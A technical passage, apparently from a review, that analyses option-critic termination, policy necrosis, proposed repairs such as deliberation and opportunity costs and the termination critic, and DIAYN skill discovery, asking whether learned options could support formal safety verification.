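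The learned rule does better in some worlds. If G always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, and the agent tries B first, the rule settles on G permanently, while an agent with forced termination keeps going back to check B. The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier proof by Sutton and colleagues that interrupting options improves a policy, because their proof assumes exact values for a fixed upper-level policy. The theorem shows that return-trained termination has no general guarantee. But option-critic explores at random, without a bonus, and terminates with some probability instead of by a hard rule, so the theorem doesn't show that it suffers this loss in FourRooms.

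The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal in FourRooms for agents without lower-level exploration, under the constant cost and averaged over the five transition settings.

| $K$ | Learned termination | Forced termination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

For every $K$, the 95 per cent interval for the difference includes zero. The eightfold improvement occurs even when no option lasts longer than one step, so longer-lasting behaviour can't be its cause.

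The absolute step counts are harder to accept. An agent that teleports to a random one of 104 cells half the time should reach the goal within 208 steps on average, whatever its policy. If it teleports with probability 1/3, the average should be at most 312 steps. Even if the other three settings all hit the 1,000-step limit, the average across all five could not exceed 704, yet the table lists 963. The preprint's description of the teleport or of the evaluation must be wrong or incomplete. Perhaps the agent never teleports onto the goal, or teleporting was turned off during evaluation. Both columns come from the same evaluation, so they can still be compared.

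Under the sparse reward, Liu and Jing measured average steps over the last 100 training episodes. With two options, learned termination was better in all five transition settings, by 12 to 24 per cent. With four, the difference was within 5 per cent either way, and with eight, learned termination was worse in all five, by 11 to 37 per cent. The abstract's claim that learned termination "contributes nothing" is therefore too strong for this setting. Its effect appears to change sign with $K$, which would make sense if it blocks exploration and a larger set of options needs more exploration.

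The result also doesn't hold for every method of learning when to stop an option. Wulfmeier, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning*, trained options by inferring afterwards which one had probably been running. On simulated robot arms that stacked blocks from camera images, their method with learned termination improved faster and scored higher than a comparable method that drew a new option at every step. They suggest that deciding whether to stop is easier than choosing among all the options each time.

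### Policy necrosis

If options that last one step do just as well, what do the extra ones add? Liu and Jing's answer starts with a fault inside each option. An option's policy in the original algorithm is a softmax, which turns a table of preference weights $w$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_\omega(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\,w(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{\,w(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the option favours its highest weight. After the agent takes action $a$, each weight changes by

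$$\Delta w(s,b)=\alpha A\,\big(\mathbf 1_{b=a}-\pi_\omega(b\mid s)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the estimated advantage of $a$ over the option's average. The original settings are $\alpha=0.25$ and $\tau=0.001$. Since the softmax divides the weights by $\tau$, every advantage is in effect multiplied by $0.25/0.001=250$.

Suppose four actions are equally likely and the agent takes one with an advantage of 0.008. That action's exponent rises by $250\times0.008=2$ relative to the others, and its probability rises from 0.25 to $e^2/(e^2+3)\approx0.71$. An advantage of 0.032 would raise the exponent by 8 and the probability to about 0.999. The agent would then try each of the other actions only about once in 3,000 visits. Updates to the favoured action would also become very small, because the factor $1-\pi_\omega(a\mid s)$ would be about 0.001. One lucky estimate early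 in training can therefore cause policy necrosis, in which the option's action in that state stays fixed for the rest of the run.

To count necrotic states, Liu and Jing first solved the grid exactly and listed the acceptable actions in each cell, meaning those that some optimal policy would take. Under the constant cost, an option is necrotic in a cell if its most probable action doesn't shorten the path to the goal. Under the sparse reward, it is necrotic if it gives the acceptable actions less than 1 per cent probability in total. The constant-cost test needs no threshold, but it also counts options whose most probable action is wrong but could still change. Both tests require knowing the acceptable actions in every cell. Anyone who can compute these for a whole system could also check its flat model directly, so the tests are more useful to researchers than to verifiers.

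*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already shown this weakness of softmax learning, with a one-state problem in which a bad starting policy stayed close to a wrong action for about eight million updates. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain that escape is so slow because, when the agent tries an even worse action, the update makes the wrong action it already favours more likely and can at first make the best action less likely. In theory the method still converges to the optimum, so a necrotic state can recover, but far too slowly to matter in a run of 1,000 episodes.

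The severity depends on the temperature. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, ran plain option-critic in FourRooms at $\tau=0.01$, which cuts the multiplier to 25. An advantage of 0.032 then raises an action's probability only to 0.43. After 5,000 episodes, all ten of their four-option agents reached the goal in every test episode, in 26.6 steps on average. These agents trained five times as long as Liu and Jing's, so the temperature may not fully explain this result. Their options still lasted only 1.46 steps on average, and Ammoura, Kayal and Daher report no evidence that the options had meaningfully specialised.

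### Repairing a single option

If necrosis is the problem, random actions during training should fix it. To test this under the sparse reward, Liu and Jing trained each agent for 500 episodes without lower-level exploration, then copied it, including the state of its random number generator. One copy continued training as before, and the other differed only in taking a random action one time in ten.

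With a single option, the unchanged copy needed 306.7 steps at the end of training and the exploring copy needed 55.4. The exploring copy was already down to 156.1 steps after ten more episodes, and the improvement appeared in all 350 runs. Neither copy took random primitive actions during evaluation, so the gain came from what the option had learned.

The next table compares this with a separate experiment under the constant cost, in which agents with forced termination were trained with or without exploration from the start. All entries are averages over the five transition settings.

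| $K$ | Sparse reward, no exploration | Sparse reward, exploration from episode 500 | Constant cost, no exploration | Constant cost, exploration throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Adding options helps a great deal without exploration but hurts performance when exploration is used from the start. In the second case, the same amount of experience has to train more policies, and the upper level has to distinguish between more options. Under the sparse reward, one repaired option does about as well as eight unrepaired ones.

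Liu and Jing repeated the comparison with neural networks in two continuous versions of FourRooms, with forced termination and 50 runs per condition. Actions move the agent directly in the first version and accelerate it in the second. Near the end of training, one option without exploration took an average of 977 steps in the first and 970 in the second, close to the limit of 1,000. Random actions reduced these averages to 299 and 250, and a bonus for randomness in the policy reduced them to 207 and 156. The accelerating agent used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure isn't limited to the extreme setting of 0.001. The experiment shows that exploration helps, but it doesn't show directly that necrosis caused the failure, because no list of acceptable actions exists for these worlds.

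In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied larger tasks and also attributed hierarchy's benefits to exploration. They trained non-hierarchical agents on experience collected by hierarchical agents in four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In three of the four, the non-hierarchical agents could match the hierarchical ones. Hierarchy was useful there for gathering experience, but much less so as a structure for the finished policy.

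### Redundant coverage

Liu and Jing's most direct measurement of coverage used the constant cost and a teleport probability of 1/2. Without lower-level exploration, a typical option was necrotic in about 59 per cent of cells whether the agent had one option or eight, so adding options did not improve the individual options. The second column below shows that the chance of every option being necrotic in the same cell fell steeply as options were added.

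| $K$ | All options necrotic | Same figure for random options | A good option exists, but the upper level prefers a bad one | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The third column is not from the preprint; it follows from the map. Of the 103 cells, 65 have two acceptable actions and 38 have one. An option that chose its action in each cell by rolling a four-sided die would be wrong half the time in the 65 cells and three quarters of the time in the 38. For $K$ such options, the share of cells where all are wrong is

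$$\frac{65\,(1/2)^K+38\,(3/4)^K}{103}.$$

The formula matches the measured values to within 0.2 percentage points. In this setting, the options seem to have learned nothing about where the goal is. If so, the upper level does all the useful learning. In each cell it chooses among $K$ arbitrary actions, and a larger $K$ makes it more likely that one of them is good.

This also affects how to read Liu and Jing's conclusion that options trained together tend to fail together, and that $K$ of them are worth roughly $K/2$ independent ones. They reason that if eight options failed independently at the average rate, all eight would fail together about 1.5 per cent of the time, well below the measured 3.9. But the dice calculation gives 3.9 per cent even with fully independent options, because a cell with only one acceptable action is harder for all of them. Liu and Jing's own estimates for this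 setting are also higher than $K/2$, at 1.9, 3.6 and 6.2 effective options for $K=2$, 4 and 8. Under the sparse reward, where the test is different, the estimates are 1.8, 2.9 and 4.1, and the options may well share some failures.

With eight options, the upper level's favourite was a bad option in 42.7 per cent of cells even though a good one was available. In another 3.9 per cent, every option was bad. Its favourite was therefore good in only 53.4 per cent of cells, up from 41 per cent with a single option. That rise is small compared with the drop from 959.5 steps to 220.5. The upper level still chooses at random one time in ten, which may explain part of the drop, because a random choice can free an agent from a loop only if it has more than one option.

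### From a good agent to an option contract

Liu and Jing studied performance, not safety, but we can infer from their results that an agent can do well even if none of its options could meet a useful contract. In the teleport setting, going from one option to eight cut the expected steps by more than three quarters but left the typical option as bad as before. If an option is right in 41 per cent of cells and its errors are independent, the chance that its most probable actions follow a shortest route of six moves is $0.41^6$, or less than half a per cent. A contract requiring such an option to reach a doorway would almost always fail, even though the whole agent usually gets there.

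An agent like this also can't be verified with the most convenient kind of proof, one that holds for every possible upper-level policy. It succeeds only if its upper level avoids the broken options in each cell, so every cell is again a decision point.

Repairing the options also doesn't restore the hierarchy. The best agent under the constant cost has one option for the whole task, and even that option is wrong in some cells. In a representative run with a teleport probability of 1/2, the exploring one-option agent still favoured a wrong action in 37 of the 103 cells.

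Even finding no necrotic cells would not establish a safety contract, because the necrosis test checks only whether an action leads efficiently to the goal. An option with no necrotic cells may still cross a forbidden cell on the shortest path, and a necrotic option may waste time without ever entering one.

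## Repairs to the termination rule

An option can serve as a transition in a verification model only if the places where it can stop are known and few. Most repairs to option-critic were instead meant to keep options from shrinking to single steps. Length alone doesn't help a verifier, because a long option that can stop in any cell still makes every cell a decision point.

### Charging the agent for each decision

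*When Waiting is not an Option* starts from the idea that choosing an option takes computation, while running one costs almost nothing. The agent therefore pays a deliberation cost $\eta$ whenever an option ends. If it arrives in $s'$ with option $\omega$ running, the value of its position is

$$(1-\beta_\omega)\,Q_\Omega+\beta_\omega\,(V_\Omega-\eta)\;=\;Q_\Omega-\beta_\omega\,(A_\Omega+\eta),$$

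with every term evaluated at $s'$. The derivative with respect to $\beta_\omega$ is $-(A_\Omega+\eta)$, so the termination probability rises only where the advantage is below $-\eta$. This is the margin that Bacon and colleagues had added by hand, and the derivation gives a reason for it: an option should continue unless switching gains more than it costs.

In the simpler version of the cost, the agent counts only the switch it is about to make, which reproduces the original margin exactly. In the other version, it also subtracts the cost of all later switches from its value estimates, which changes $Q_\Omega$ and $V_\Omega$.

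Longer options have a lower average cost per step. Suppose an option continues with the same probability $\kappa$ at every step. Its expected discounted length is $1/(1-\gamma\kappa)$, so its average cost per step is $\eta(1-\gamma\kappa)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is $\eta$ for a one-step option ($\kappa=0$), $0.109\eta$ for an option with $\kappa=0.9$, and $0.01\eta$ for one that never ends. Most of the reduction comes from the first few extra steps, but every further step still lowers the average, so no finite length minimises it. This fits Wan and Sutton's result that a single never-ending option is best when there is only one task.

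The experiments used four Atari games and costs from 0 to 0.03. The termination probability quickly rose to 100 per cent without a cost but fell with one, by an amount that depended on the scale of each game's returns. The table shows final scores.

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Next switch only, 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
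| Next switch only, 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Next switch only, 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| All switches, 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| All switches, 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| All switches, 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| All switches, 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| All switches, 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| All switches, 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

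A cost of 0.020 on the next switch gives higher scores than no cost in all four games, but scores don't change smoothly with the cost. When the agent counts all switches, the Asterix score rises from 700 to 8,700 as the cost increases from 0.010 to 0.025, then drops to 2,450 at 0.030. The table has one score per setting and no measure of spread, so some of these jumps may be noise. Either way, the results give little guidance for choosing $\eta$ on a new task.

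The claim of better interpretability rests on Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The agent trained with a cost kept the same option for long stretches and ended it only at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction. Intersections would make good abstract states because they are few and easy to identify. But the evidence is a picture of the agent's path, and a contract has to cover every place where an option could have stopped.

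The termination rule does not keep an option's set of end states small. An option stops wherever some alternative is worth more by a margin of $\eta$, so its end states depend on the estimated values of all the other options and can change when any of them improves. In Amidar, the values happened to cross at intersections, so options ended there. In FourRooms, *The Termination Critic* found that agents with a deliberation cost tended to settle on options whose termination probability was close to 0 everywhere or close to 1 everywhere. The first kind rarely ends and the second ends at once, and neither gives a short list of end states.

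More recent work calculates how long options should run. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) solves for the best termination behaviour given the deliberation cost and the size of the errors in the agent's model. In one of its two cases, the agent learns the model from limited data. In the other, an outside input changes while an option runs, but the agent sees it only when the option ends, so the plan becomes less accurate until then. A verifier faces the same trade-off, because longer options reduce the number of calls in a proof but may increase the error in each call.

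### Training options to end in predictable places

The termination critic removes reward from the termination rule. The intra-option policies still learn from reward, but each termination function learns to make the option's final state predictable. Liu and Jing call both this method and the deliberation cost stopgaps that keep $\beta$ away from 1 without removing the reason it moves there. That description fits the deliberation cost, which keeps the advantage in the rule and offsets it, but it fits the termination critic less well because the critic's rule doesn't contain the advantage.

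Let $\bar P_o(x)$ be the share of all calls of option $o$ that end in state $x$, averaged over the states in which the agent starts the option. The objective is to minimise the entropy of this distribution,

$$H(X_f\mid o)=-\sum_{x}\bar P_o(x)\,\ln \bar P_o(x).$$

An option that always ends in the west doorway has entropy 0. One that ends equally often in the west and north doorways has entropy $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and one that ends equally often in all 104 cells has entropy $\ln 104\approx4.64$.

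Averaging over the starting states before taking the entropy is essential. If moves never fail, a one-step option with a fixed policy has only one possible end point for each starting state. Its entropy would be zero if computed separately for each starting state, and the degenerate option would get the best possible score. After averaging, its end points are spread over the grid and its entropy is high, so the objective penalises one-step options directly.

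To reduce the entropy, the agent has to know how a change in $\beta$ at one state affects where the option ends. It learns this from an option model, $P^o(x_f\mid x_s)$, the probability that the option ends in $x_f$ when it starts in $x_s$:

$$P^{o}(x_f\mid x_s)=\beta(x_s)\,\mathbf 1_{x_f=x_s}+\big(1-\beta(x_s)\big)\sum_{x}p^{\pi}(x\mid x_s)\,P^{o}(x_f\mid x).$$

Here $p^{\pi}(x\mid x_s)$ is the probability of moving to $x$ in one step under the option's policy. The option either stops at its current state or takes a step, after which the same two cases apply. The equation has the same form as the one for a value function, so the agent can estimate the model with the usual methods for learning value functions. The model then serves as the critic, evaluating the termination function as a value function evaluates a policy. The model is undiscounted, so its entries are the ordinary probabilities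 that a verifier needs.

In each state along a path, the main term of the update compares how often the option ends there with how often it ends in the states where it would stop if it continued. Suppose 60 per cent of calls end in the west doorway and 2 per cent in a cell in the middle of the room, from which the option nearly always goes on to the doorway. The difference in log frequencies is $\ln 0.02-\ln 0.60\approx-3.4$, so the termination probability in that cell falls. A second term corrects for end points that are common overall but unlikely from the particular start. In a three-state test world, the two terms worked better together than either did alone.

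The larger experiment used a FourRooms maze that the agent saw as an image from above. The goal moved among eight fixed locations every 20 episodes. The upper level's value function received information about the goal, but the options did not. In the published examples, the termination-critic options have a high probability of terminating in tightly concentrated regions and a low probability elsewhere. The method also learned faster on average than option-critic with a deliberation cost, across all the settings tried for each.

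A separate experiment tested whether predictable options help planning. The researchers built many sets of four options, with each option aimed at a goal cell, and varied the goals and how tightly termination clustered around them. They added the primitive actions, ran ten rounds of value iteration, a standard planning method, and averaged the value of the resulting policies over every possible goal. Sets with lower entropy generally produced better plans. The learned termination-critic options did about as well as the better sets with random goals, while the deliberation-cost options did only slightly better than primitive actions alone. Even completely random options helped a little, so better planning is weak evidence that a set of options is well structured.

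This repair is the most promising for verification because it trains the property that an abstract model needs. It could also improve on the hand-written doorway options. The hand-written option that crosses from the north doorway to the west doorway reaches its target at most 59 per cent of the time, because slips can end it early. A learned option that stops only in the west doorway would keep going after a slip and could reach the target almost every time, provided its policy also works in the neighbouring room.

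The objective doesn't determine which state the option ends in, since any single end state gives zero entropy. Which one it settles on depends on the course of training. In the three-state world, termination settled on the most visited state as long as its initial termination probability was not too low. Doorways are likely end points because many paths go through them, but a much-used cell in the middle of a room would satisfy the objective equally well. Training doesn't always converge on a single end point either. Some of the FourRooms options ended in more than one region.

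A more technical gap is that an option that never ends gets a perfect score. The entropy is meaningful only if the probabilities of ending in each state add up to 1, but for such an option they are all zero, so the formula gives an entropy of 0. Training didn't collapse to this solution in the experiments, but *The Termination Critic* leaves a general way of preventing it as an open problem. This matters for verification because the transition probabilities of an option that may run forever add up to less than 1, and the missing part could hide any amount of unsafe behaviour.

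Low entropy also describes an option's average behaviour, but a contract has to hold from every start. An option might end in the west doorway on 99 per cent of calls and be spread evenly over the other 103 cells on the rest. Its entropy would be only about 0.10, compared with a maximum of 4.64, yet it could end anywhere in the grid. The failures may all come from a few rarely used starting cells, where the option could fail every time. Even if it ended in the doorway on 99 per cent of calls from every start, a hundred calls in a row would all end there only about 37 per cent of the time.

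### A cost that follows the value gap

The opportunity-cost option-critic that Ammoura and colleagues proposed keeps the deliberation cost but removes the need to choose $\eta$. The cost of ending option $\omega$ in state $s$ has the target

$$y(s,\omega)=\max\Big\{0,\;Q_\Omega(s,\omega)-\max_{\omega'\neq\omega}Q_\Omega(s,\omega')\Big\},$$

which is how much the agent would lose by moving to the next-best option. If the running option isn't the best one, the target is zero.

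In the earlier example of two options worth 0.90 and 0.88, the cost is 0.02 while the better option runs, so its termination probability falls even under a greedy upper level. The cost is 0 while the weaker option runs, so its termination probability still rises. Unlike a fixed margin, the cost scales with the rewards. The method does not help with duplicates, because two options of equal value have a gap of zero and the cost therefore lowers neither one's termination probability.

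If the agent learned the cost by maximising its return, the cost would fall to zero. The return with costs is the ordinary return minus the costs paid, so with the policies and terminations held fixed, a lower cost always gives a higher return, and zero is the lowest cost allowed. Ammoura and colleagues therefore fit the cost to the value gap with a separate loss function. The gap depends on value estimates that themselves include the cost, and whether the cost and the gap always converge together is an open question.

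Their FourRooms test compared this method with plain option-critic, two fixed deliberation costs, and a flexible one that shrinks as an option gets longer. The flexible cost comes from *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture* (Leal, Melchiades and Ramos, 2025). After 5,000 training episodes, every agent reached the goal in every test. The table gives averages over ten training runs. A termination counts as a switch only if the agent then picks a different option.

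| Method | Steps to goal | Terminations | Switches | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.46 |
| Fixed cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.73 |
| Fixed cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.33 |
| Flexible cost | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.28 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 2.99 |

The opportunity cost gives the shortest paths, and its options last twice as long as those of plain option-critic. But much of the added length comes from removing terminations that had no effect because the agent picked the same option again. Without a cost, this happened after more than half of its terminations. The average stretch under one option (total steps divided by one more than the number of switches) lasts about 3.2 steps both without a cost and with the opportunity cost, so by this rough measure the agent changes its behaviour equally often.

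Crossing a room takes about twice as many as three steps, so many of these options must end in the room's interior. With the flexible cost, options last 27 steps on average. But the agent takes more than twice as many steps to reach the goal as it does without any cost, so it seems to stay too long with options that are doing badly.

In Pinball, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the opportunity-cost agent reached the new goal 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the fixed-cost agent and 15 per cent for the flexible-cost agent. The standard deviations across the ten runs were 27.4, 38.2 and 26.8 percentage points, respectively. Since each run's score must be a multiple of 10 per cent, the fixed-cost figures are possible only if one run succeeded in all ten episodes, another succeeded in eight episodes, and the other eight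 runs never succeeded. The 34-point gap between the opportunity-cost and fixed-cost agents is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The fixed-cost agent may also have been a weak baseline. Its cost was 0.02 in a game where even an idle step carries a 1-point penalty. Unless the experimenters rescaled the rewards, this cost is negligible, and the agent was nearly the same as plain option-critic. The reported Pinball results cover success, return and episode length but not option length or switching, so they don't show whether the options stayed long.

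Fast adaptation helps performance but makes safety harder to prove, because the costs change with the values and the options' end points shift with them.

### Making options differ

Kamat and Precup tackled domination and duplication by giving the agent a bonus for options that choose different actions in the same state. With the bonus alone, one option still came to dominate in a simulated walking task, so they also replaced the termination rule. Under the new rule, $\beta$ rises in states where the options differ more than average and falls where they differ less. In FourRooms, this agent learned the first task at about the same speed as option-critic but recovered faster, by almost 70 steps, after the goal moved.

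The rule compares against an average, so it can't push $\beta$ up everywhere or down everywhere. The size of the end set depends on how unevenly the differences are distributed. If the options disagree only in the four doorways, those four cells are above average and the other 100 are below, which is ideal for an abstract model. If they disagree about equally everywhere, small random variations put roughly half the cells above average. Kamat and Precup's maps show more termination near the doorways, but option-critic's maps do too.

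A bonus for making options different can also fail to make the upper level use more than one of them. Hyun, Choi and Kwak (2019), in *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer*, rewarded option-critic for increasing the Hellinger distance between its options' action probabilities, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. All their agents also had a deliberation cost. In the one run they tabulated for each Atari game, the most-used option's share in Asterix fell from 99.5 to 56 per cent with the bonus, but in Seaquest a single option ran 100 per cent of the time both with and without it.

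### Learning where options may start

A contract also needs a start set, and option-critic lets every option start everywhere. *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) gives each option an interest function $I_\omega(s)$, a learned measure of how suitable the option is in each state. The upper level picks option $\omega$ with probability proportional to $I_\omega(s)\,\mu(\omega\mid s)$. If the interest is always 0 or 1, the function defines an ordinary initiation set. Intermediate values let the agent learn the function by small adjustments.

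In FourRooms with four options, this agent needed roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic, averaged over 70 runs. Its options specialised in different parts of the grid, and each terminated mostly in particular rooms, while option-critic's options terminated everywhere. The comparison favours the new method because the experimenters fixed $\mu$ to choose uniformly at random, which the interest function could correct but plain option-critic could not.

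Khetarpal and colleagues note that they didn't design the method to cure degenerate termination or test it for planning. Like the termination function, the interest function in this experiment is a sigmoid, so a verifier would again need a cut-off to get a definite set of states. The cut-off would have to leave at least one option available in every cell.

*Attention Option-Critic* gives each option a learned mask that fades out parts of the observation, and the training penalises masks that resemble each other. In FourRooms the observation identifies the current cell, so each mask corresponds to a region of the map. In one example, option-critic used a single option 88 per cent of the time and left two of its four options unused. With attention, it used all four, for 19.5, 34.3, 8.1 and 38.1 per cent of the time.

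These regions largely stay the same, so attention is one of the few repairs that help with stability under retraining. Option-critic's options kept changing even after performance had levelled off, whereas the attention-based ones remained similar and kept their regions when the goal moved. *Attention Option-Critic* argues that this stability makes it easier to predict where an option will end, although it doesn't measure the end points. The regions also aren't strict start sets. The reported probability that an option runs in a cell where its attention is below 0.01 is 0.17, which is far too high for a contract that assumes this never happens. With eight options, some runs failed to converge in the available time.

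### Known end points, unknown paths

The repairs can make options longer, and the termination critic can gather their end points into small regions, but neither effect gives an option a meaning. Kamat and Precup's agent for a one-legged hopping robot ends its options while the robot is in the air, just before it comes down. We therefore know when the agent chooses again, but not what either option does. The same is true of an option that reliably ends in an unremarkable cell in the middle of a room, though a verifier can still use that cell as an abstract state.

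A more serious gap is that better termination can't make an option safe along the way. An option that always walks through the unsafe cell in the northwest room to the west doorway has an entropy of zero, and so does one that always walks around the cell to the same doorway. The termination critic therefore doesn't favor the safe option.

Making the unsafe cell absorbing repaired the abstract model, but it can backfire when used in training. An option that enters the unsafe cell on one run in ten now has two end points and an entropy of about 0.33. If it enters on every run, it has one end point again and its entropy returns to zero, so it scores as well as an option that never enters the cell.

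A penalty in the task reward would train the intra-option policy to avoid the unsafe cell, but it wouldn't bound how often the policy fails. The learned option model is closer to what a proof requires because, when the unsafe cell is absorbing, one of the model's entries is the probability that an option started in a given cell ends in a violation. In the termination critic, that entry is a neural network's estimate with no stated margin of error. A verifier could use it to find suspicious starting cells but would still have to compute or bound the true probability for each one.

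## DIAYN: skills defined by being distinguishable

Every learned option described so far learned at least part of its behaviour from a task reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) removed that reward. Its method, DIAYN, rewards an agent for visiting states that reveal which skill is running. If each skill kept to a separate region of the world, a verifier could use those regions as abstract states. The objective pushes skills apart, but it does little to control how far apart they end up or where the borders between them lie.

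### Mutual information and the reward

DIAYN's objective uses entropy, which the termination critic applies to an option's end points, to measure uncertainty about the skill code $Z$. If an agent draws one of four codes with equal probability, the entropy $H(Z)$ is $\log 4\approx1.39$. (The logarithms are natural, and the unit is the nat.) Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives its two equivalent forms, which for states $S$ and codes $Z$ are

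$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=H(S)-H(S\mid Z).$$

Suppose there are four equally likely skill codes. If the state always identifies the code, $H(Z\mid S)=0$ and the mutual information is 1.39 nats. If the state only narrows the codes down to two equally likely ones, 0.69 nats of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. The mutual information also equals $H(S)-H(S\mid Z)$, so it is high when the skills together visit many states but each skill visits few.

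DIAYN maximises

$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z),$$

where $A$ is the action. The term $-I(A;Z\mid S)$ stops skills from being told apart by actions alone. An observer can't see how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move, so two skills that differ only in grip should count as the same. On the right-hand side, $H(Z)$ is constant because the designer fixes a uniform distribution over codes. The agent therefore has to make the code easy to infer from the state while acting as randomly as it can.

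Computing $p(z\mid s)$ exactly would require adding up over all states and skills, so DIAYN trains a neural network, the discriminator $q_\phi(z\mid s)$, to estimate it. The estimate makes the objective a lower bound, because the average of $\log q_\phi(z\mid s)$ can't exceed the average of $\log p(z\mid s)$. At the start of each episode the agent draws a code and keeps it until the episode ends. On every step it receives the reward

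$$r_z(s)=\log q_\phi(z\mid s)-\log p(z),$$

and the discriminator trains on the same states to name the code more accurately. The learning algorithm adds the bonus for random actions separately, with a weight of 0.1. With four codes, the reward depends on the discriminator's confidence as follows.

| Probability given to the running code | Reward (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
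| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.39 |

Drawing the codes uniformly also prevents one kind of degeneracy during training. In option-critic, an option that performs better early on gets most of the training. Eysenbach and colleagues found the same effect in Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier skill-discovery method that learns the distribution over codes. When the distribution was learned for 50 skills, the effective number of skills in use fell by about a factor of ten. With a fixed distribution, every skill continues to be trained, although an upper-level policy can still rely on a single skill later.

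### The 2018 experiments

Some skills solved standard tasks that the agent had never received a reward for. On an inverted pendulum, several skills balanced the pole, each at a different place on the track. In mountain car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, some skills reached the top in different ways. Among the simulated robots, the two-legged half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, flip and fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and walk along many curves, but none of its skills walked in a straight line.

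Eysenbach and colleagues measured diversity by scoring every skill on the usual task reward. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, others scored between 100 and 1,000, and those that fell over immediately scored less than 100. Standard algorithms trained directly on the hopper task reach 1,000 to 3,000. The wide spread shows that the skills behave differently, but not that each has a describable purpose. People named selected skills "running" and "diving" after watching them.

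DIAYN's hierarchical experiments used a time scale set by hand. An upper-level policy picked a skill, ran it for a fixed number of steps and picked again. The half cheetah, which had to clear hurdles, switched skills every 10 steps. The ant, which had to visit five waypoints in order for a reward of 1 each, switched every 100. On both tasks DIAYN did better than three non-hierarchical methods, including one with an exploration bonus.

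The ant did better still in a variant of DIAYN where the discriminator sees only a chosen function $f(s)$ of the state. For the ant, $f$ computed the robot's centre of mass, so skills earned reward only for taking the body to different places, not for moving the legs differently in the same place. This was the only experiment to guide the skills this way, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as adding supervision. This variant is the most interesting for a verifier because a designer could choose $f$ to contain the variables in a safety property. The skills would then at least differ in something relevant, even if their boundaries didn't match those of the unsafe region.

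The hierarchy can also start a skill in states that its training did not cover. During training, a skill starts where an episode starts, but the upper-level policy starts it wherever the previous skill left the agent after 10 or 100 steps, perhaps in mid-flip. Good task scores show that this often works, but a contract for the skill would have to cover all of these starting states.

### Four skills in FourRooms

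The objective requires little separation between skills. For example, in a version of FourRooms, moves never fail, the agent can also stand still, and episodes last 20 steps and begin in the middle of the northwest room. An agent with four codes could learn one skill that steps up, one down, one left and one right, each of which then stands still. No two skills share a cell after the first move, so a well-trained discriminator identifies the code with certainty, and each skill earns $\log 4$ on every step, or 27.7 nats in total.

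Now suppose that each skill goes to a different room instead. The reward per step can't exceed $\log 4$, so no skill can earn more than 27.7 in total, and some may earn less. If the skills for the northeast and southeast rooms share the first six steps of their routes, the discriminator can give each of them only a probability of 1/2 on those steps. Each then earns 0.69 instead of 1.39 per shared step, which lowers its total to 23.6, so this arrangement scores lower even though a person would call it more diverse.

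This is why skills trained to be distinguishable can each move a short way and then stay still. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that a slight difference in states makes skills distinguishable without making them "diverse in a semantically meaningful way". They used the bonus for random actions to counter this. In this example, choosing evenly among the five actions adds at most $0.1\times\log 5\approx0.16$ nats per step, about 12 per cent of the main reward. A skill can collect most of that bonus while roaming over a large region, but it gets none if it stands still.

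The bonus also affects where the borders fall. A skill has to act less randomly near a border to avoid straying into another skill's region, so regions with short borders score better. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude from their analysis of grid worlds that the DIAYN objective favors borders at bottlenecks. In FourRooms, the obvious division is one skill per room, with borders at the doorways. That division would suit a verifier very well, but it scores only slightly higher than having each skill stand still, and training still has to find it.

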